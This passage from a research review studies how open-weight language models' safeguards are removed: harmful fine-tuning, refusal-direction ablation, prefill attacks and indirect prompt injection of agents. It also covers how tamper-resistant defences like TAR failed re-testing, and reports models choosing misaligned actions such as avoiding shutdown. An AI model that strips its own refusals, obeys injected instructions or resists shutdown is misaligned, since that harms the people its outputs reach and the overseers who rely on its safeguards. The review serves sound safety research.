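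### Opposite effects of post-training

In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were slightly harder to turn harmful than the pretrained models they came from, as one might expect, since models learn to refuse during post-training. Post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and its pretrained counterpart averaged 0.84, where higher scores mean more harmful. Their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the three other sizes of Qwen3.

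In the Llama 3 family, by contrast, the post-trained models usually became more harmful than the pretrained ones. The difference was clear at 1 billion parameters but very slight at 3 and 8 billion.

The parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain the difference. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models refused more often than the pretrained ones and gave lower-quality answers to harmful requests. The pretrained and post-trained Llama 3 models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave higher-quality answers.

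Hossain and colleagues also read ten responses from each of several models before and after harmful LoRA training. After training, post-trained Llama-3-8B replied directly to all ten requests. The pretrained version replied directly to five and continued the text of the request in three, as pretrained models do. Post-trained Qwen3-4B still refused two of the ten, and its pretrained counterpart refused none. Ten responses per model is a very small sample, and a direct reply can still be safe, but what they found agrees with the scores.

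Post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and makes it better at answering questions. Harmful fine-tuning removes most of the refusals but leaves much of the skill, which the harmful variant then uses. The added skill seems to have outweighed any remaining resistance in Llama 3 but not in Qwen3. The experiment doesn't establish why, because it covers only two model families and Alibaba has published few details about Qwen3's safety training. It does show that knowing whether a model has had safety training is not enough to predict which of two models will produce the more harmful variant.

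### Starting scores and final scores

The two Mistral models suggest that an ordinary evaluation doesn't help much to rank models by their risk after release. Before any tampering, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64, which is high for a released chat model, and the pretrained Mistral-7B scored 0.31. The lower score probably reflected poor instruction-following rather than caution, since four of the ten responses that Hossain and colleagues read were incoherent. Tampering narrowed the gap between the two models from 0.33 to at most 0.04. In the worst case, Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90 and the pretrained model reached between 0.86 and 0.90, like every other undefended model of its size.

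Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developer put substantial work into safety training, reached 0.88. In the sample of ten responses, it refused three requests before tampering, while Mistral-7B-Instruct refused none. After a search for the most harmful usable variant, the two models differed by only 0.02.

Predicting that each variant would score the same as its original gives an error of 0.26 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and at least 0.55 for the pretrained version. A single guess of 0.88 for every undefended model with 7 to 8 billion parameters is off by at most 0.02. That guess was made with hindsight, so it isn't a real forecast, but it shows that scores after a determined attack are quite similar across models, even though scores before the attack are a bad guide to them.

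One reason is that StrongREJECT scores cannot exceed 1, and after 40 tries at each attack most models are close enough to that limit that little variation remains for the starting score to explain. Weaker attacks leave more room for differences. With ten harmful examples, Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8% and Llama 2's to only 50.0%, and with 100 examples the gap narrowed to about 12 points. Even in that experiment, the starting rates were only 1.5 points apart, too close to predict which model would be more resistant.

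The size of the increase can also be misleading. Mistral-7B-Instruct had less safety to lose than the pretrained model, so the much smaller rise in its score, 0.26, doesn't show that it was more resistant. A model that fully answered every harmful request before fine-tuning would show no increase, and its score would count as perfectly persistent. Evaluators who report that a score persists therefore need to also report the score itself.

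Hossain and colleagues also tested two larger models, with 30 tries per attack instead of 40 and fewer harmful examples. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. After jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89. A guess of 0.88 would have matched the worst case for Qwen3-32B and been 0.05 too low for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Larger size gave no visible protection. If anything, a more capable model may score higher because its harmful answers are more specific and convincing.

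### Harmful answers from a damaged model

The worst cases above exclude variants that lost too much ability. For Qwen3-8B, a variant had to answer at least 53% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 59% for the original model. Hossain and colleagues also repeated the selection without any such limit, taking whichever variant had the highest StrongREJECT score. For Qwen3-8B after harmful full fine-tuning, that variant answered only 18% of the questions correctly.

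A model this damaged can still score well on a test designed to catch useless answers because the judge does not check whether the instructions in a specific and convincing response would work. Fine-tuning can teach a model to produce confident, detailed text even as it destroys much of what the model knew. Based on the harmfulness score alone, this variant would rank among the most dangerous, although it might be of little practical use.

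Hossain and colleagues compared changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy and StrongREJECT score in 48 cases, covering six models and eight attacks, and found that they were only weakly correlated (rank correlation −0.39). Variants that became more harmful tended to lose more ability, but there were many exceptions, so neither measure can replace the other.

When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss of ability instead of 10%, the scores rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. These two models therefore seemed resistant partly because the 10% limit excluded variants that were more harmful but had lost slightly too much ability. The post-trained Qwen3 models still tended to score below the pretrained ones under the looser limits.

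Imprecision in the MMLU-Pro scores matters most for weak models. A model that starts at 25% can lose at most 2.5 percentage points and still count as usable. The standard error is about 1.8 points, so whether a variant qualified would often depend on chance.

### Coverage of the tests

Hossain led the project with colleagues at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026) describes the 21 models as leading and among the most popular, but they are small. Today's leading models have upwards of a trillion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in the main comparison. The results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct make it less likely that the problem is confined to small models, but two models and a narrower set of attacks are weak evidence about systems more than ten times larger. In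 the same statement, Hossain says more cautiously that current defences do not seem strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe once anyone can modify it.

Nearly all of the harmfulness results depend on StrongREJECT. Hossain and colleagues rescored the responses with a second judge, a small model that runs locally, and found largely the same patterns. This is a useful check against one judge's mistakes, but the second judge is not fully independent because it was trained on scores produced with the first judge's written rubric. Both would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as giving high ratings to instructions that sound expert but are wrong.

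The search also covered only part of what an attacker could do. In a side experiment with harmful LoRA training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues let the search program choose between training algorithms, and the best score stayed at about 0.63. Using more harmful examples raised it to about 0.70 with a similar loss of ability. An attacker with more data or a new method might exceed the reported worst case for any model in the comparison.

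All of these tests used models that could give harmful help but had learned to decline. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for example by filtering its training data. Hossain and colleagues did not test such models, and how easily refusals can be removed is weak evidence of how much training it would take to teach a model something it never knew.

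## What stays when only refusal is removed

Harmful fine-tuning often removes some of a model's general ability along with its refusals. A more selective kind of tampering suppresses the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of four families of open models in this way and measured what else was affected.

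They tested the models as agents, able to act through software tools as well as write text. They measured refusal with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. They also measured resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a document or a calendar invitation, to make it take actions its user never requested.

| Property | After suppressing refusal | Result |
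|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful agent tasks | fell from 29–85% to 0–3% | overturned in all four families |
| General knowledge | close to the original | largely kept |
| Function calling (correct use of tools) | close to the original | largely kept |
| Hazardous procedural knowledge | close to the original | largely kept |
| Resistance to injected instructions | close to the original in three families | kept in three of four |

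The loss of refusal is dangerous because the models kept the abilities a criminal would need, such as tool use. The modified version of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, completed 73% of harmful tasks. Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale had already shown that a single model could lose refusal and keep its abilities, in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*. Their modified agent could complete tasks such as bribing officials.

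Completion needs to be measured separately from refusal because an agent that rarely refuses may also rarely succeed. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), one system explicitly refused only 8.7% of harmful requests but gave successful harmful answers to 1.3%.

The starting rates in the table come from AgentHarm and would differ on another test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the unmodified GPT-OSS-120B complied in 0.9% of harmful cases when testers placed it at an unsafe decision point in a prewritten sequence of actions, and in 47.0% when another model played out the scenario with it. Chat refusals also can't substitute for a test of tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat answers with tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that some models refused a request in chat but carried it out when they had a tool. In the worst case, the model carried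 out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

### Refusal as a direction in the activations

A model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, and the activations can contain more or less of it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a direction in each that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

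The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing. When they strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests, including one for three health benefits of yoga. Refusal therefore depends on this direction, and the direction is enough to produce a refusal. These results don't establish what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues say it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

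The same change can be built into a model's weights. Arditi and colleagues tested models modified this way on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). These are the scores before and after the change for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
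| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Knowledge and mathematics scores changed by at most 1.5 points, some up and some down, but TruthfulQA scores fell in every model family. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. These results fit a simple geometric picture in which suppressing one direction among thousands leaves most of the activations intact, so only abilities and behaviours that rely at least partly on that direction should change.

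Harabor, Ye and colleagues altered the activations of 16 models in *Ghost Hunt* and found that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss damage to the models' written answers, so stable scores don't rule it out. GSM8K is a better check because the model has to work through a problem. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), requiring a one-letter answer itself suppresses refusals on WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP scores therefore measure what a model knows whether or not it is willing to help, and there is little reason to expect them to change when refusal is removed.

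### Safety training in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the effect of safety training to the first few words of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When Qi and colleagues started the pretrained model's answer with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate for the pretrained Gemma-7B fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Pretraining had already taught both models how a text that opens with a refusal usually continues, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by making that opening likely.

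To check whether it had worked this way, they took written answers to harmful requests and compared the chat model with its pretrained version at each position. If $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer before position $k$, the difference at that position is

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

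where $v$ runs over every possible next token and $\pi$ is the probability that each model gives it. $D_k$ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both the Llama and Gemma families it was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would. When Qi and colleagues supplied more and more of the harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

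If safety training mainly changes the openings of answers, that would help explain why so little fine-tuning is needed to undo refusals. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens changed most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six weight updates. It would also explain why a variant that no longer refuses can be so competent, because safety training would have left the knowledge needed for the rest of the answer in place.

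### What later work confirms and qualifies

Several later studies reproduce the basic results. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing a single direction disabled refusal in four models. The models had other features related to refusal, but these did not restore it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* tested 23 ways of controlling how an answer begins on 50 open models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates approaching 100%. Some large reasoning models withstood generic openings but not ones tailored to them.

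The claim that a single direction controls refusal has held up less well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because a request was unclear. Each category had its own direction, though they shared a common core. Wollschläger and colleagues, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found families of directions that can each control refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that suppressing one direction worked in small Qwen3 models but was insufficient in those with 8 billion parameters or more.

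*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that when models reason in writing before they answer, their refusals depend on that reasoning as well as on the activations, so changing only the activations has less effect. For GPT-OSS-120B, *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies three separable directions that bear on refusal. Yet this model was among those Siu and colleagues modified, and refusal collapsed in all four of the model families they studied, so a more complicated mechanism evidently need not make refusal harder to remove.

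*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) disagrees more sharply. In that study, no single direction scored above 0.73 at distinguishing refusal from compliance, compared with about 0.85 for a measure that used all the activations. None of the internal changes it tested removed refusal; only supplying the start of the answer did. Arditi and colleagues had presented their paper as proof that such a direction exists in the models they tested, and had warned that the finding might not generalise. The 2026 result suggests that the warning was justified, though it supports the point about opening words.

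"Shallow" also needs some qualification. Models may still recognise harm internally when their words no longer reflect it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. Shallowness also seems to result from common training methods, not from a limit on what training can do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard one. Between positions 20 and 100, where the standard method's effect has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one.

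### Survival of changes aimed at something else

Of the properties Siu and colleagues found largely intact, injection resistance is the one a developer would most like to rely on as a safeguard. It held in three of four model families, which is weak evidence that it generally survives the removal of refusal. If each family had an even chance of keeping it, at least three of the four would do so 31% of the time. The fourth family also shows that injection resistance can change when refusal is the only target.

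It plausibly held in the others because safety training teaches models to refuse requests with harmful content, while an injected instruction may look harmless, such as one to forward an email. Following it is wrong because it didn't come from the user. Results for unmodified models suggest that refusing harmful requests and resisting injected instructions are largely separate behaviours. According to its developers' report, the open model *K2-Horizon* (2026) fully refused 58.2% of 194 directly malicious tasks but only one of 40 tasks with injected instructions. It still stayed below the report's threshold for actionable harmful help in 15 of those 40, mostly without refusing. There is also evidence of a gap in the opposite direction. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt security incidents for five models and found more harm in cases with no attacker than in cases with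 injected text.

None of this shows that injection resistance would survive a change aimed at it. For comparison, most of Llama 2's refusals survived training on everyday instructions but not training on harmful examples. Surviving an untargeted change shows that a property doesn't depend much on whatever that change altered, which is a far weaker claim than that the property is hard to remove on purpose.

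Whether a property survives a change that doesn't target it depends on how much the two overlap. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* examined changes to activations that were meant to adjust behaviours other than refusal. Depending on the behaviour, these changes raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, which the paper attributes to overlap with refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, changes in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

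How evaluators test a property can also make it look more intact than it is. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) studied changes intended to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and often still refused plainly worded harmful requests, but jailbreaks became substantially more effective. An average can mislead similarly. In *RepIt* (2025), Siu, Henry and colleagues removed refusal on chosen subjects from five models while preserving it elsewhere, so a test that left out those subjects would have missed the change.

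Someone who modifies an agent for private use has little reason to make it obey strangers, but someone who publishes a variant for others might. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, most of them uploaded by individuals and some downloaded millions of times. They ask how a user could tell whether the maker of such a model had added a backdoor along with the advertised change. A user would have the same problem telling whether the maker had lowered the model's resistance to prompt injection.

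### A direct test of injection resistance

A direct test would make three sets of variants from each of several original models. The first set would have refusal suppressed, the second would get ordinary benign fine-tuning, and the third would be trained specifically to follow instructions found in documents and tool results. All three would need the same utility limit and a comparable search for effective settings.

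Each task would come in two versions, identical except that one contains an injected instruction. The measure for a model $\theta$ could then be

$$a(\theta) = \Pr(\text{act} \mid \text{instruction read}) - \Pr(\text{act} \mid \text{no instruction}),$$

where "act" means taking the action that the injected text calls for. Subtracting the second term removes actions that the agent would have taken anyway. Counting only cases in which the agent read the instruction matters as well. In the rebuilt attacks on commercial products in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the injected text reached the model in just 108 of 166 logged sessions. An agent that never opens the relevant page would otherwise appear resistant.

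An agent may also read an injected instruction and ignore it only because it is irrelevant to the task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calls this incidental bypass and distinguishes it from principled rejection, where the agent detects that the instruction is illegitimate. The paper's measure of resistance could not separate the two. Testers could separate them by varying how well the injected instruction fits the task. If resistance disappeared whenever the instruction seemed relevant, most of it was probably incidental. Testers should also have the user give the same instruction directly, to confirm that the variant can carry it out.

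Resistance would persist in the worst case if $a$ rose by no more than the chosen tolerance in every targeted variant. That seems unlikely, because *Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* reports that changes to the weights can strengthen agents against such attacks, and if training can raise a property, it can probably lower it too. If the targeted variants followed injected instructions but still refused harmful requests, resistance and refusal would be separable in both directions. If both fell, they would probably share some internal basis, which might explain the fourth family.

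The test would need more tasks than the 40 in the K2-Horizon report. At that size, a rate of 15% has a standard error of almost six percentage points, which is too large to check a tolerance of five points. With 400 independent tasks, the standard error would be just under two points.

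## Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work after someone changes a model's weights. Claiming that a safeguard does this is an explicit prediction about modified versions of the model, and other researchers can test it by fine-tuning the model themselves.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, checks how unsafe the result is, and adjusts the model so that the next attack achieves less.

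They used TAR mainly to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A simpler method first suppressed the knowledge by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text towards random values. TAR then made the suppression harder to undo by minimising

$$\lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

Here $A$ is a simulated attack and $A(\theta)$ is the model after that attack. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low when the model before the attack still predicts ordinary text well and its activations are close to their earlier values. The two $\lambda$ values set how much each goal counts.

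The defence took 750 rounds, and each simulated attack lasted 64 steps, where a step is one update to the weights. Working out exactly how a change to the starting weights would affect the model at the end of an attack takes a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead calculated which change would make the attacked model safer and applied it to the model as it was before the attack.

The choice of $L_{\text{safe}}$ made a large difference. When the objective was to maximise the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fell again. Making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about hazardous text worked better, and eventually impeded the simulated attacks from start to finish.

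The defended models underwent 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. The last column gives pre-attack accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU, first without TAR and then with it.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | MMLU, without → with TAR |
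|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The four other defences tested on biosecurity averaged between 61% and 66% after the same attacks, so TAR appeared to be a large advance. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. The gain for refusal was much smaller. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

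The average could also hide a few successful attacks. If 22 attacks left accuracy at 28% and four restored it to 70%, the average would be about 34%. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods, and against some settings unlike those in the simulated attacks.

### Re-running the attacks on TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR's biosecurity version and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful answers towards random noise. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 attacks. A later version, which cites their re-test, claims resistance to hundreds of steps, based on 26 attacks.

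Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the original attacks on TAR with the original code, running each five times with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third brought accuracy back to only about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the original results were reproducible. But for all three attacks, the best of the five runs exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. None of the attacks lasted more than 1,000 steps. RepNoise failed similarly once they shuffled the training examples, which the original code had kept in a fixed order.

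An attack that works one time in three will usually fail in a single test, but an attacker who runs it five times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. When a model's weights are public, the attacker can keep the best result, so a defence that holds on most runs gives little protection.

Two other small changes made the attacks more reliable: replacing the paper's own training program with a widely used standard one, and slightly adjusting the training schedule. Qi and colleagues found the new schedule by examining how TAR worked. On the defended model, the training error rose sharply in the first few steps, and the resulting oversized updates seemed to damage the model. A schedule that avoided this instability largely restored the hazardous knowledge every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their safety measure partly to avoid a defence that worked only in the first few steps,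 but TAR still seems to depend partly on those steps.

Scores also depended on how the questions were asked. An early release of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and read its written answers, it scored over 45% without any fine-tuning. The second release fixed this but became much too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

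The most informative test used training data without the hazardous material. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text covering knowledge its developers had meant it to keep largely restored its hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Because such data could not have taught the models the missing information, they must still have had it, and the defences had only made it harder to reach. A developer could run this test on any safeguard that supposedly removes knowledge, without collecting dangerous data.

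### Developers' claims and outside tests

TAR fits a wider pattern described in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed research on such defences. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams test the defences, the best withstand only around several hundred training steps.

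The two figures use different units, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. A step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would cover 9,600 examples. The gap is real for TAR, however, which failed within 1,000 steps despite the original claim that it withstood 5,000.

Casper and colleagues also conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On that view, a defence can only make an attack take more effort. Qi and colleagues compare a claim of limited resistance to a safe's rating, which may certify that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A tester can check that rating, and a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

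Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to run the same search for effective attacks on five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all released by their makers. TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score by 0.12, from 0.88. But even before tampering, the TAR model answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of this loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The utility limit doesn't count this loss, because it compares a variant with the already weakened defended model. Since a less capable model also gives less convincing harmful answers, part of the 0.12 may reflect lost competence rather than refusals that survived tampering.

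Another of the five, CRL, was somewhat better against accidental damage. Its average score after benign fine-tuning was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues re-implemented seven defences and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models, using the settings from the original papers. Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) changed the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the average harmfulness score was still at least 0.70.

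Several of these defences were designed for less powerful attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful training data. They searched for the best settings for two defences, Booster and a second implementation of TAR, and then searched again for the best attack on each defended model.

| Defence and model | Score after weakened attack, undefended → defended |
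|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 → 0.41 |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 → 0.22 |

Every defended model scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack. The same defence can therefore be very effective or nearly useless, depending on what the attacker can do. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B might matter to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and can limit what attackers can do, but not to a developer that publishes weights.

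### Measuring safety throughout an attack

Most of these tests measure a model before an attack and again at the end. A safeguard that lasts 400 steps before collapsing then gets the same result as one that collapses after 50, though the first costs an attacker more. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point $t$ they multiply safety $S(t)$, the error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions, by capability $C(t)$, the average accuracy on three general tests. Their summary score adds up this product over the attack:

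$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

The metric is called the tamper resistance integral. Its published values run from 0.145 to 0.358, so they appear to be averages over the run rather than totals. The metric multiplies safety by capability at each point, so a model can't score well by being safe at first and capable later.

TAR ranked last of 11 models. The paper gives its score as 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the text. During the attack, its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. That safety value means the model answered about 8% of the questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably failing to give usable answers, which counts as safety under this measure.

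The repeated measurements showed that models did not decline steadily and sometimes recovered for a while, so the final result can depend on when testers stop the attack. The single summary score is harder to interpret, because a model can do well on it without resisting the attack if it is generally capable and knows little about the hazardous subject. Phi-3-Mini, an ordinary Microsoft model with no special defence, ranked first. For example, one model could have a safety of 0.40 and a capability of 0.70 throughout, while another has a capability of 0.50 and a safety that falls from 0.75 to 0.40 halfway through. Both would score about 0.28, and only the full curves would show that the second had a safeguard that the attack removed.

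Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only 100 questions per test, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The gap between the best defended Llama model (0.321) and an undefended one (0.316) is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Defences applied after pretraining may only hide what a model knows, so a developer could instead try to stop the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They filtered text related to biological threats out of some models' training data and otherwise trained the models identically. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, while another used a trained classifier to restore harmless ones in the last stage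 of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers tried to measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill. A model can score 46% on the standard WMDP biosecurity questions by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

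The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing defences added after pretraining. The filtered models also passed the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text left their hazardous knowledge unchanged, while the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than just suppressing it.

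Outside researchers still need to test the 10,000-step figure before anyone compares it with the several hundred steps in the review. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and they designed the attacks on their own models, as Tamirisa and colleagues had. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computing required would not stop a determined person. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data might be the real obstacle, because producing the WMDP questions and related texts cost over $200,000.

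Filtering also doesn't help when the model can get the information elsewhere. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this at first, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given such passages. An agent that can search the web might therefore get around the filter, though O'Brien and colleagues note that its user could also search for the same information.

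Filtering seems to work less well for propensities. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for harmful and toxic text, and found that they were not consistently harder to make harmful by fine-tuning. They suggest that technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can become toxic or compliant without learning any particular fact. If so, many variants of a filtered model could keep its low score on a test of hazardous knowledge but not its refusal rate. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that one model with safety built into its pretraining gave many more harmful answers after changes to its prompts or internal activations, without any fine-tuning.

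### Adding examples of good behaviour to pretraining

A developer can also try to shape a model's propensities by adding text to its pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

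Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but useful to an AI with its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second set.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
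|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't.

All four models then received the same post-training, which included over two million example conversations. On the first set of questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained. This comparison is rough because the earlier test did not include the instruction. The added documents lowered average performance on seven ability tests by at most four points.

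Surviving post-training is much easier than surviving an attack, because post-training is also meant to make a model safer. However, this post-training targeted slightly different behaviour, as its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests. The model with good examples became slightly more misaligned during post-training. In the test, the model also only chooses between two written options, which may not predict what it would do as an agent.

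### Whether models return to their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safeguards added late are fragile because language models are elastic. A pretrained model resists change, and if it is changed, further fine-tuning tends to return it to its pretrained behavior. They also expect rebound, meaning that a model with more alignment training returns faster.

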